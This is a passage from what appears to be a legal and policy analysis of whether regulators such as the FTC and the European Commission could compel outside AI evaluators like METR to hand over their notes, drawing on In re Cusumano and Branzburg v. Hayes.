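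Evaluators can help readers by stating what has been left out of a report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, begins by stating that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. Readers still have to trust METR, but they know they are relying on it to have noted every important redaction.

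Secrets can also leak from outside evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and, in May, tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

### Whether a regulator could demand the evaluators' notes

The FTC could probably get most of METR's notes on a developer, because a secrecy agreement with the developer doesn't override a civil investigative demand. The self-critical analysis privilege wouldn't protect the notes, even in courts that accept it, because METR is examining another company, not itself. If METR's staff keep their notes on Anthropic's equipment, the FTC could also demand them from Anthropic, and METR might have no say.

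METR's best argument would come from *In re Cusumano* (1998). Microsoft, defending against the government's antitrust case, wanted two professors' notes and recordings of interviews with employees of its rival Netscape. The First Circuit let the professors withhold them. It compared scholars to journalists, who also depend on people speaking to them in confidence, and pointed out that Microsoft could question Netscape's employees directly.

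Like the professors, METR publishes research and relies on candid insiders. But the professors were resisting a private company, and in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) the Supreme Court refused to let journalists withhold their sources from grand juries. A court would probably make METR produce notes of what it measured. It might be more willing to protect the name of an engineer who had complained in confidence, especially if the FTC could learn about the problem another way.

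Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request material from a model's provider, so the Commission could ask for any METR report that the provider holds, but not for notes that only METR has.

Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could request the material supporting a licensed verifier's report, which would presumably include the verifier's notes. But the bill lets developers restrict note-taking by the annual auditors. A developer worried about later demands could forbid notes altogether, and officials could then ask only for what the auditor remembered.

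If agencies routinely collected evaluators' notes, developers would have a reason to give evaluators less access, and a voluntary agreement would allow them to do so. An agency should therefore go to the developer first. In the example demand, the authority would get item (d) from the developer and go to the evaluator only with a specific question, such as whether the developer dropped its two hardest tests the week before the release. An evaluator who was in the office that week may have recorded this in their notes.
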